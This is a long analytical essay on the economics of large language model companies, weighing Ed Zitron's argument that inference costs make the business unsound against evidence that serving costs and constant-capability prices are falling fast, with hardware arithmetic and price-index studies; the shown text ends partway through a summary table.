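# Will cheaper inference make large language model businesses profitable? The argument and its historical comparisons

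## The objection, the reply and what would settle them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text someone gives it. This lets it answer questions, draft documents and write software. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known companies whose main business is selling access to these models. They pay for computing every time someone uses a model, and critics have argued since at least 2024 that this running cost makes the business unsound. The most persistent critic is Ed Zitron, a public relations consultant who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. As late as November, he wrote in *Running Dry* (Zitron, 2026) that the underlying economics of AI "don't really make sense". Defenders usually answer that computing gets cheaper. They point out that processing power, storage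 and bandwidth all did, and that the internet outlived the crash in internet shares that began in 2000.

### What a model company sells

A large language model processes and generates text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. This requires two kinds of computing, training and inference. Training creates the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well, and its cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Inference runs the finished model on accelerators (chips built for AI work) to answer each request, so its cost grows with use.

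In April 2026, as Zitron noted in *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*, Anthropic's list price to software developers for its model Claude Opus 4.7 was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Sending it a 3,000-word document and getting 750 words back would have cost four and a half cents. An agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools and itself, can cost hundreds of times as much. One user of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, estimated that a single request cost about $11.

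Both companies also sell subscriptions, with flat fees of $20 to $200 a month for the main plans, and OpenAI provides a great deal of free use. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but only 50 million paying subscribers, according to Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, calculated from press reports that free users accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. Anthropic relies more on business customers, who bring in roughly 80 per cent of its revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

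Ordinary software has hardly any cost of this kind. Once a word processor exists, serving one more customer takes only a little storage and bandwidth. Naked Capitalism's *Has Ed Zitron Found the Fatal Flaw with OpenAI* (2025) extends the contrast to railways, which were expensive to build but cost next to nothing per extra passenger, and concludes that AI is viable only if inference becomes comparatively cheap.

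Cost of revenue is the direct cost of serving customers, which for a model company is mostly inference. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting that cost. Operating profit is revenue minus all running expenses, including research, staff and marketing. Sevilla and colleagues put the usual gross margin for software at 60 to 80 per cent, and OpenAI's at about 30 per cent for the last months of 2025.

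### The objection

Zitron's objection has taken three forms, and evidence against one can leave another untouched. The simplest is that each sale loses money. In September 2025 Zitron wrote in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* that it was "not profitable to provide model inference", and that startups building on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models were buying at prices on which the supplier also lost money. Obsolete notes that every new customer would then deepen the loss, but replies that the accounts leaked to Zitron in 2026 show OpenAI's revenue well above its cost of revenue in both 2024 and 2025. Those accounts appear to refute the objection for OpenAI's paying customers taken together. The answer is less clear for free use, because Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI books the inference for free users as marketing. Some kinds of paid use may also lose money. Axios' *Don't get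 used to cheap AI* reported in March 2026 that complex queries do, but gave no figure for what one costs.

By June 2026 Zitron was making a stronger argument. In *AI's Brokenomics* he says that sales could bring in more than they cost to serve and still fall short of the research bill. A lab cannot pause training to save money, because its models would "drift into obscurity". He therefore counts training as a cost of goods sold, whereas the companies book it as research. Obsolete rightly objects that this is "a totally different argument" from the claim about losses on each sale. Still, a product that rivals overtake within months needs constant replacement, and a company can hardly call that optional. But the reclassification hides the fact that training costs do not rise with each extra customer, so a lab with a positive gross margin can at least grow towards covering them. Anthropic covered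 them in the June 2026 quarter, when it made an operating profit of $974 million with training included, as Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO*.

The flat-fee complaint is that a gym knows roughly what its members will cost, whereas a subscriber to a language model may ask a question a week or run agents all day. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, ran long coding tasks on various plans until it hit their limits. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that a $200 Anthropic plan yielded up to $8,000 of tokens a month at list price, and a $200 OpenAI plan about $14,000.

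SemiAnalysis assumed a gross margin of 75 per cent on tokens at list price. On that assumption, an Anthropic subscriber who used the entire allowance, worth $8,000 at list price, would cost the company $2,000, and the plan would break even if the subscriber used a tenth of it. The break-even point for the OpenAI plan is 5.7 per cent. Zitron rejects the gym comparison, calculating that three heavy users at $14,000 each would wipe out the fees of 2,000 people who pay $20 and barely use the service. At SemiAnalysis's assumed cost it would take about a dozen heavy users, which is still very few. A test of the limits cannot show how many subscribers come near them.

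GitHub Copilot shows both the problem and the obvious remedy, which is to bill by use. Zitron cites a Wall Street Journal report that in early 2023 Microsoft was losing, on average, more than $20 a month on each user who paid $10. In April 2026 GitHub announced that it would bill every plan by use from June. Zitron doubts that customers will pay the full rate once they see it, and he points to Uber, which used up its annual token budget in a single quarter. Cheaper inference would help directly, because halving the cost of a token doubles the share of the allowance that a customer can use before the plan loses money.

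### The reply

The best-known statement of the reply is in *Three Observations*, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in February 2025. He claimed that the cost of using "a given level of AI" falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He compared this with Moore's law, which he put at a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every eighteen months. Over three years, Altman's rate would cut the cost by a factor of about a thousand, while Moore's law would multiply the number of transistors by four.

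The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published the same rate three months earlier. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a fixed score on an exam-style test. He wrote that this price was falling faster than the cost of computing fell in the PC revolution or the cost of bandwidth fell in the dot-com boom. He added that the pace might slow, because the fall had several independent causes and it was unclear how much further some of them could go.

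Both men were describing a constant-capability price, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a fixed level of performance at a given date. Zitron had criticized that measure in August 2025 in *How to Argue With an AI Booster*, published in Where's Your Ed At. He argued that sellers set token prices and may cut them for reasons unrelated to cost. OpenAI, for example, reduced the price of its o3 model almost as soon as Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4. Newer models also "reason", writing long stretches of intermediate text before they answer, so a single task uses more tokens.

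Appenzeller concedes a good part of this. He attributes some of the fall in prices to competition between firms that host open-weight models (models anyone may download and run), which reduced their profit margins. He also notes that OpenAI's leading model of late 2024 cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. The two sides disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. The price of a fixed level of performance was falling sharply, even though the best model of the day was not getting cheaper.

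In *Is the "cost of inference" going up or down?*, a reply to Zitron, David Crespo argues that the debate uses the wrong test. He compares model companies with shops that sell televisions. A shop earns a percentage on whatever set the customer buys. It never needed a $500 set to become worth $200 so that it could keep the difference, and competition would have stopped it from doing so. A model company can likewise add a margin to every token and benefit when customers spend more. This seems right about gross margin, but OpenAI also has to build next year's model, whereas a television shop doesn't have to design the televisions it sells.

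The reply describes a trend over years, but buyers of computing power faced a hardware shortage in 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*, calls access to computing power the industry's biggest chokepoint. He quotes an Anthropic manager, who explained that the company barred an outside agent tool from its subscription plans because they "weren't built for" that pattern of use. SemiAnalysis, in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, also expected a lack of computing capacity to hold back Anthropic's growth. When chips are short, their owners can charge more for each hour of use, so a token may cost more to produce even while engineers get more tokens out of each hour.

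### One equation and three conditions

A line of arithmetic holds the whole dispute:

operating profit = Q(p − c) − F

Q is the number of tokens a company serves in a year, p is its average revenue per token, c is the average cost of serving one, and F is its research and other fixed spending. Q includes free tokens, which bring in no revenue and so lower p. If the company loses money on each sale, p is below c. If research spending causes the loss, p is above c but Q(p − c) is smaller than F. A flat-fee plan loses money on any subscriber whose tokens cost more to serve, at c each, than the subscriber pays. Treating training as a cost of goods sold moves spending from F to c without changing the total.

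If c falls and everything else stays the same, profit rises by Q times the fall. Three conditions must hold for a loss to disappear.

The argument requires that prices not fall along with costs. If rivals push p down as fast as c, the percentage margin stays the same but yields less money, unless Q grows enough to make up for it. In Crespo's shop example, a seller who adds a fixed mark-up m to cost earns a gross profit of m × Qc, which shrinks if c falls and use does not grow. The economist Dean Baker bases his case against the labs on this problem. In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) argues that open-weight Chinese models already do most of what customers want at low prices, and that nobody will earn trillions of dollars a year by selling cheap AI. A hardware shortage keeps p up, but it also raises c and limits Q.

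Tokens used per dollar of revenue must not rise enough to cancel the saving. Extra use by developers who pay by the token does the seller no harm, because their payments rise in proportion. Subscribers and free users pay the same however much they use, so their extra use spreads the same fees over more tokens. In the equation this also appears as a fall in p, but it is caused by users rather than competition, and the company can stop it with usage limits or metered billing.

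The company must also spend enough on inference for the savings to matter. It can save at most Qc, its total spending on inference. If its fixed spending, F, exceeds its revenue, Qp, it would lose money even if inference were free, because its loss, F − Qp + Qc, is greater than Qc. Fixed spending must also not grow enough to absorb the savings, but another of Altman's observations gives a reason to expect that it will. He says that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor.

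An invented company sells 10 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million. Each million costs it $6 to serve, and its fixed spending is $70 million.

| Case | Revenue | Serving cost | Fixed spending | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100m | $60m | $70m | −$30m |
| Cost per token halves, nothing else changes | $100m | $30m | $70m | $0 |
| Cost and price both halve | $50m | $30m | $70m | −$50m |
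| Cost halves, subscribers use twice the tokens for the same fees | $100m | $60m | $70m | −$30m |
| Cost halves, the saving goes into a larger training run | $100m | $30m | $100m | −$30m |
| Inference is free, but fixed spending is $200m | $100m | $0 | $200m | −$100m |

When cost and price both halve, the company keeps its gross margin of 40 per cent but loses more than before. To break even, it would have to serve 35 trillion tokens, three and a half times as many. OpenAI was in the position shown in the last row in 2025, when its research and development alone cost more than its entire revenue, according to the leaked accounts that Obsolete reproduces.

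## What it costs to produce a token

The cost per token, c, depends on what a company pays for an hour of computing and how many tokens it produces in that hour. An accelerator costs its owner nearly the same whether it is busy or idle, so engineers make inference cheaper mainly by producing more tokens per hour. The cost per token can vary more than tenfold with the length of the prompt, the speed the user wants and how many other people are using the model at the time.

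### One request, from prompt to answer

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. An accelerator chip stores them in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to it, and has to copy them into its arithmetic units to use them. Its speed can therefore be limited either by how many calculations it can do per second or by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the memory can deliver.

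When someone sends a long document and asks for a summary, the model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. For every token, the model also computes keys and values, which are numbers it uses when processing later tokens. It stores them in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

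The model then generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. In this stage, called decode, the chip rereads the weights and the request's cache for every new token but does only one token's worth of arithmetic. The arithmetic units are therefore idle most of the time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed.

Batching puts that idle capacity to use. If a hundred people are waiting for answers, the chip can read the weights once and advance all hundred answers by a token, so each request bears a hundredth of the cost of the reading. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, in which prompts are short and one chip does all the work:

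time per token = the larger of (weight bytes ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × batch size ÷ operations per second)

Producing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The chip also has to read the parameters from memory, but it can do this once for a whole batch of requests. As long as the reading takes longer than the arithmetic, adding a request to the batch takes no extra time and lowers the cost of all the others. Once the arithmetic takes longer, a bigger batch slows every request without lowering the cost per token.

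Real prompts are often long, and each request has its own cache, which grows in proportion to the text it covers. Requests in a batch can share one reading of the weights, but the hardware must read each request's cache separately. The arithmetic grows faster than the cache because the model compares each token of the prompt with all the earlier ones, so doubling a prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

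### A worked example

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, considers a realistic case in which Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, runs on an Nvidia GB200 rack. The rack links 72 accelerators closely enough to work as one machine. It performs 720 million billion four-bit operations a second, and its memory delivers 576 terabytes a second. Kimi has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and B is the number of requests in the batch.

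The formulas are:

arithmetic time = tokens × B × (weight operations ÷ four-bit speed + attention operations ÷ eight-bit speed)

weight operations per token = 2 × active parameters

attention operations per token = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

memory time per pass = (weight bytes + cache bytes per request × B) ÷ memory bandwidth

Attention is the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, using units called heads that work in parallel. In prefill, applying the weights takes 64 billion operations per token, which takes 0.71 milliseconds for 8,000 tokens. Attention brings the total to about one millisecond per request. Reading the weights from memory takes 0.87 milliseconds for the whole batch.

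During decode, the rack reads the weights a thousand times, which takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of requests. Kimi's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 300 megabytes at the average length of 8,500 tokens, and reading it a thousand times adds 0.5 milliseconds per request. Each request also needs 0.09 milliseconds of arithmetic for the weights and 0.19 milliseconds for attention, given Kimi's 64 heads, 61 layers and compressed cache.

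| Stage | Arithmetic | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B ms | 0.9 ms |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.3 × B ms | 868 + 0.5 × B ms |

Prefill leaves the memory idle and decode leaves the arithmetic units idle, so operators run pieces of one request's prefill during the decode passes of others. A full cycle then takes as long as the larger of the two column totals. Epoch AI calculates that the totals are equal at about 870 requests, but it uses 0.5 for decode arithmetic where its own earlier calculation gave 0.3. With 0.3, arithmetic takes 1.3 × B milliseconds, the totals are equal at about 1,090 requests, and output levels off at 770,000 tokens a second instead of 670,000. The article gives 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another, perhaps because its published totals come from a more detailed model in which attention overlaps less with other work.

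None of these ceilings is realistic. With 870 requests in the batch, each user would receive about 770 tokens a second, about twenty times the 35 that Epoch AI treats as the slowest acceptable speed. Epoch AI therefore fitted the model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design. The fit has chips reaching 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, and adds five milliseconds to each decode step.

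The arithmetic then takes 2 milliseconds per request, and the fixed delay is 5 seconds per thousand tokens. At 35 tokens a second, a thousand-token answer takes 28.6 seconds, which leaves time for about 11,800 requests and gives 412,000 tokens a second, close to Epoch AI's final figure of 400,000. Using 0.5 for decode arithmetic gives 357,000, so the slip hardly matters. But the rack needs more than 11,000 simultaneous requests to reach that rate, and with 870 it would produce about 93,000 tokens a second.

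SemiAnalysis has since measured the same model, rack and request size. At 64 tokens a second per user, each chip handled 8,980 tokens a second. Eight-ninths of those were input, so the rack produced about 72,000 output tokens a second, while the fitted formula predicts nearly 300,000. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6* gives a lower figure, equivalent to 37,000 per rack at 50 tokens a second per user. The two figures are inconsistent, since slower service should allow more throughput. Presumably they come from different sets of runs. Either way, 400,000 looks like a target for very good engineering rather than a normal result. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest Kimi experiments in its data used far less than a full rack.

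The same chips produce far fewer tokens when prompts are longer. Epoch AI estimates that raising the input from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, a length that coding agents easily reach, cuts the number of output tokens by a factor of 40.

### From tokens to dollars

To turn throughput into money, divide the hourly price of the hardware by the number of tokens it sells in that hour:

cost per token = hourly price ÷ (tokens per hour × utilisation)

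SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts a very large cloud company's cost of owning and running a GB200 chip at $1.86 an hour in July 2026, or $134 an hour for the whole rack. A rack can cost $3.3 million to buy, according to *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026). Spread over five years, that price accounts for $1.05 of the $1.86. Utilisation is the share of paid-for time that an accelerator spends on useful work.

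| Output tokens per second from one rack | Cost per million at full utilisation | At 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $0.09 | $0.37 |
| 72,000 (SemiAnalysis, 64 per user) | $0.52 | $2.07 |
| 37,000 (SemiAnalysis, 50 per user) | $1.01 | $4.05 |

Each figure also covers the eight million input tokens that come with a million output tokens. Moonshot charges $4.00 per million output tokens and bills input separately, so on these numbers it would lose money only if its software were slow, its machines were mostly idle and it earned little from input. A company that rents its chips also pays for the owner's profit. At a hypothetical rent of $4 an hour, every figure in the table would slightly more than double.

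Demand varies through the day, so a company that buys enough chips for the busiest hour has idle ones at night. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, tries to even out demand through its prices. Its *Models & Pricing* page lists peak rates for seven hours each weekday and half those rates at all other times. The discount makes sense because using chips that would otherwise sit idle costs almost nothing extra.

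### How engineers lower the cost

Each of the main serving techniques reduces some quantity in the formulas above, usually at the expense of another.

Storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision takes fewer bytes. At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi's weights would fill two terabytes, and reading them a thousand times would take 3.5 seconds instead of 0.87. Nvidia's recent chips also do four-bit arithmetic at least twice as fast as eight-bit. Lower precision can make a model less accurate, however. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 model scored very slightly better at eight bits than at four, but their school mathematics test is too easy for such models to reveal much.

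Kimi is a mixture of experts, a model that divides most of its weights into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. This cuts the arithmetic per token to about a thirtieth of what it would be if every token used every weight. It saves much less on reading weights from memory, because the tokens in a large batch together use nearly all the blocks. A mixture of experts therefore needs very large batches to be cheap, which favours companies with many users.

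Operators can reduce how much the chips read by spreading the blocks over more of them. A group of 32 chips can share one copy of the weights, whereas four groups of eight would each read their own. The chips then have to pass tokens to one another, and the links inside a GB200 rack carry about nine times as much data per chip as the network between ordinary servers. In tests with DeepSeek R1 at 60 tokens a second per user, Patel and colleagues found that each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a similar chip in an eight-chip server.

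Kimi compresses its cache by storing a short summary of each token, which takes 35 kilobytes, instead of the full keys and values, which would take about a megabyte. Without compression, reading the cache would add almost 15 milliseconds per request to the decode stage instead of 0.5, and the rack would have room for about 1,400 requests at a time instead of about 40,000. However, compression makes attention in decode take three to four times as much arithmetic.

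Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes through the large model. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own choices. Some models have extra components that do the guessing, which is called multi-token prediction. NVIDIA assumes in its Kimi benchmark that each pass yields 2.49 tokens on average. For DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues found that multi-token prediction cut the cost in one configuration from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, input included. The technique uses spare arithmetic capacity to save memory reads, so it helps less as batches grow. Epoch AI estimates that it triples decode throughput at a fixed batch size but at most doubles throughput for the whole request, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

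Prompt caching lowers the number of input tokens that need prefill. An agent resends its whole history at every step, and a chatbot starts each conversation with the same instructions, so the operator can keep the cache for the repeated part and process only what is new. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* includes a setup for chat in which 70 per cent of the cache is reusable. Reusing that share would roughly halve the arithmetic in the worked example. DeepSeek charges a thirtieth of the normal input price for cached tokens.

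Using separate machines for prefill and decode improves efficiency without changing the amount of work. On shared machines, a long prompt that arrives during decoding delays other users' answers. With two pools of chips, the operator can also tune each pool for its own task. At almost every speed Patel and colleagues tested, separate pools produced more tokens per chip than shared machines.

The savings don't simply multiply, because one technique can limit another. Speculative decoding, for example, needs idle arithmetic units, and large batches leave fewer of them. The software also has to support the combination. Patel and colleagues found that four-bit weights, separate machines and experts spread across many chips each worked reasonably well on AMD's hardware but performed poorly when combined.

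### The price of speed

A provider can deliver answers faster by running smaller batches or by dividing each request among more chips, but both raise the cost per token. Erdil shows that adding chips eventually makes answers slower. The time spent reading from memory falls in proportion to the number of chips, but the chips also have to exchange results at every layer, and in his model the delay from this grows roughly with the square root of their number.

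At the fastest possible setting in that model, the chips spend twice as long exchanging data as reading memory. Each token takes three times the reading time, so it costs about three times the minimum. This result assumes short prompts, a language model that uses all its weights for every token, and links between chips that have some delay but unlimited capacity.

Speed costs far more in practice. For Kimi on the GB200 rack, SemiAnalysis reports a cost of $0.058 per million tokens, input included, at 64 tokens a second per user. The cost rises to $0.334 at 103 tokens a second and $0.705 at 141. Serving a user 2.2 times as fast therefore costs 12 times as much per token, and the number of requests in progress falls from about 1,200 to 27. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that is about 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues argue that the trade-off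 between speed and cost explains this price without special hardware.

A provider with few customers has to run small batches. The cloud company Lambda tested Kimi K2.6 on an eight-chip Nvidia server with 32 requests at a time and got 1,408 output tokens a second. At the $1.73 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis estimates for those chips, a million output tokens would cost $2.73. That is five times the figure for the well-filled rack, even though Lambda's requests had half as much input per output token.

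### Two outside estimates

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size of their models or the throughput of their machines, so outsiders have tried to estimate the cost from public information. The software engineer Sean Goedecke made two such estimates in *AI inference is obviously profitable*, a June 2026 reply to Zitron's claim that everyone loses money on inference.

Goedecke's first estimate uses four old Nvidia chips, A100s from 2020, which can run a model with 70 billion parameters and produce about two million tokens an hour. The chips cost $20,000 each, or $1.83 an hour for all four over five years. Electricity and cooling add 26 cents an hour, for a total of about $1.04 per million tokens. OpenAI charges $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 mini, one of its smaller models, so Goedecke considers reported gross margins of 70 to 80 per cent very plausible.

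The arithmetic is right, and his throughput figure is conservative. Two million tokens an hour is 556 a second. Four A100s can read 140 gigabytes of weights about 57 times a second, so a batch of ten requests would be enough to reach that rate, and the chips have room for many more.

Other assumptions make the cost look lower than it is. He leaves out the servers around the chips, the building, the staff and the cost of borrowing. He also suggests that low utilisation adds little to the cost per token because lightly used chips last longer, but at 25 per cent utilisation they would have to last twenty years to keep that cost the same, and they would be obsolete long before then. If they still last five years, the cost rises to about $3.80 and most of the margin on GPT-5.4 mini disappears.

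Goedecke counts only output tokens because each input token is much cheaper, but there are usually many more input tokens. In the Kimi example, processing the input (prefill) accounts for about three-quarters of the arithmetic. Customers also pay for input, so leaving it out lowers both the estimated cost and the estimated revenue. The main gap in the estimate, which he acknowledges, is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how large GPT-5.4 mini is.

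Goedecke's second estimate relies on competition. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so others should soon undercut any company with a large profit margin. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sold for 87 cents per million output tokens, and he concluded that this was probably close to the cost of serving it.

The full price was $3.48 when DeepSeek released the model on 24 April 2026. Three days later the company announced a 75 per cent discount until 5 May, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026), and it later extended the offer to the end of May. On 22 May DeepSeek made the cut permanent, according to Yicai's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*. So 87 cents was the regular price when Goedecke wrote.

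It didn't last, though. Within days DeepSeek had announced a peak-hour price of $1.77 (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). From 16 August it charged $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", which points to a shortage of capacity, so the increase doesn't prove that the company had been selling below cost.

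The more serious problem is that no other host matched DeepSeek's price in June. Token Monopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* compared 15 hosts on a month's work of 150 million input and 30 million output tokens. DeepSeek charged $91, the next cheapest host $160 and the median host $336. If rivals could have served the model for 87 cents, some should have charged close to that. The price alone doesn't show whether DeepSeek was much more efficient, helped by its larger batches, or accepted thin margins or losses to win customers.

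Measurements in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* put the cost at $0.30 per million tokens, assuming eight input tokens for every output token and the ownership costs of a very large cloud company. Serving a million output tokens and the eight million input tokens that go with them would then cost $2.70. At DeepSeek's June prices, customers paid 87 cents for that output and about $3.50 for the input, or about $4.40 in total, if none of the input came from a cache. On those assumptions, DeepSeek covered its costs as long as it kept its chips busy more than about 60 per cent of the time.

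By November the hosts' prices were higher and closer together. DeepInfra (2026), itself one of the hosts, listed eight providers of the August version of V4-Pro. The cheapest charged $2.60 per million output tokens, and most charged $3.96, the same as DeepSeek's peak rate. Companies with different hardware and numbers of customers are unlikely to have identical costs, so most of the hosts were probably following DeepSeek's price. Open-weight prices are therefore weaker evidence of costs, though hosts that train no models of their own still have to cover their computing bills or find investors who will.

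At least one host, the cloud company Crusoe, appears to cover its serving costs comfortably. It sold DeepSeek R1 at $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens, and Patel and colleagues estimated that serving them cost at most $0.23 and $2.96. For requests with eight times as much input as output, these figures give a gross margin of 71 per cent when the machines are fully busy, and Crusoe would break even at a utilisation of about 29 per cent.

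Serving open-weight models thus looks profitable for a company that keeps its machines reasonably busy, which refutes the claim that inference always loses money. This doesn't show that the leading American models are also profitable to serve. Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Rai, or nearly 13 times DeepSeek's peak price. Some of that difference is probably profit, and some is probably the higher cost of running a larger model. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50 per cent on its GPT models and that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. Since GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much as Kimi per output token, Epoch infers that GPT-5.5 is a much larger model.

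## How fast the cost has fallen, and why

"The cost of AI" can mean the list price of one model, the constant-capability price (the least a buyer must pay for a fixed level of performance), or the provider's own cost per token (c in the profit equation). List prices are public, and researchers can work out constant-capability prices from them, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their cost per token.

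The list price of an existing model hardly changes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80 per cent of the paid revenue there in early 2025, and Anthropic never changed its price. Among models that stayed on sale from one week to the next, the average price fell 14 per cent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. Weighted by use, the average rose about 11 per cent a year, because Google and DeepSeek each launched a popular model at a promotional price and later raised it.

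The price of a given level of capability falls mainly when a new model comes out. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists OpenAI's price per million input tokens as $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023, $10 for GPT-4 Turbo that November, $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. For a customer who stayed with OpenAI and switched models each time, the price fell about 3.7-fold a year. In February 2025 Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, so for a customer willing to change supplier, the price of GPT-4's performance had fallen about 20-fold a year.

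Neither price shows the provider's cost. If a company finds a cheaper way to serve a model but leaves the list price alone, it keeps the saving, which does not appear in any price index. If it cuts the price to match a rival, the index falls even though the company's cost has not.

### Following one score through time

To compute a constant-capability price, a researcher picks a test and a score. Take 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. For every model that has sat the exam, the researcher needs its score, the number of tokens it used and its list prices at each date. Then:

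cost per question = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

constant-capability price at date t = the lowest cost per question among models on sale at t that score at least 75 per cent

This price falls in steps, when a cheaper model reaches 75 per cent or when a company cuts the price of a model that already does. If the price goes from P₀ to P₁ in T years, it has fallen by a factor of (P₀ ÷ P₁)^(1/T) a year.

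Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, track the cost of reaching exactly this score. At the end of January 2025, the cheapest model to reach it was one in OpenAI's o3 series, at $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. The price had fallen 725-fold, or a little over 80-fold a year.

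Some of that fall can come from shorter answers, because a stronger model may reach the same score with much less reasoning text. The cost of answering a question can therefore fall faster than the price of a token.

### The measured rates

That example is extreme. Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI repeated the exercise for many scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and found an average fall of 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), their full report, dates this trend from 2023. Rougher evidence suggests a similar pace since OpenAI fully released GPT-3 in November 2021.

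Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a lower figure by a similar route. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, matched archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a test. Instead of tracking one threshold, they fitted an equation to all the scores at once:

log(cost of running the test) = a + b × log(share right ÷ share wrong) + r × time

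The coefficient r is the rate at which cost changes at a fixed score. The analysis includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on practice papers for a US mathematics competition called AIME, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks. The analysis summarises this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The programming figure is very uncertain. It comes from 13 data points, and its 90 per cent interval runs from a 47 per cent annual rise in cost to a 32-fold annual fall.

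Gundlach and colleagues also measured the cost of running whichever model had the best score at the time, and found that it rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The two results are compatible. Suppose the price of computing falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing. The best model then costs ten times as much to run as its predecessor did, while achieving the old score costs a tenth of what it used to.

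Economists have another way to hold quality constant, which they developed for goods like computers. A hedonic index uses every model on sale, not only the cheapest. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, first estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, and then fitted this equation to list prices:

log(price) = a + b × capability + month effect

The month effects show how the price of a fixed capability changes. From one month to the next:

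change in month effect = change in average log price − b × change in average capability

Zhu's data cover 3,208 models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average log price of the models in the index rose by 0.07 a year, but the adjustment for their improved capability subtracted 0.58 a year. The index therefore fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40 per cent. The whole decline came from better models selling at roughly the old prices. An index that tracked each model's own price fell by only 7 per cent.

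Zhang and colleagues fitted a similar equation to the OpenRouter data, but weighted each model by its use and also held speed, context length and a few other features constant. They found that prices measured this way fell 71 per cent a year. The average price customers paid per token fell only 17 per cent a year, because they kept moving to better models. On a logarithmic scale, customers took about a seventh of the improvement as lower prices and the rest as higher quality.

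Du's estimates are the weakest of the set. Du collected 62 launch prices by hand and sorted them into tiers by price. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, while flagship models showed no clear trend. But a price tier isn't a fixed level of capability, and sorting models by price limits how far the price within a tier can fall. Du's example of a price path in the middle tier begins with GPT-4 at $30, although that tier is supposed to end at $5. The fitted curves explain less than a third of the variation in prices.

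| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Reaching a score, five benchmarks | 2023–2026 | 92% | 13 |
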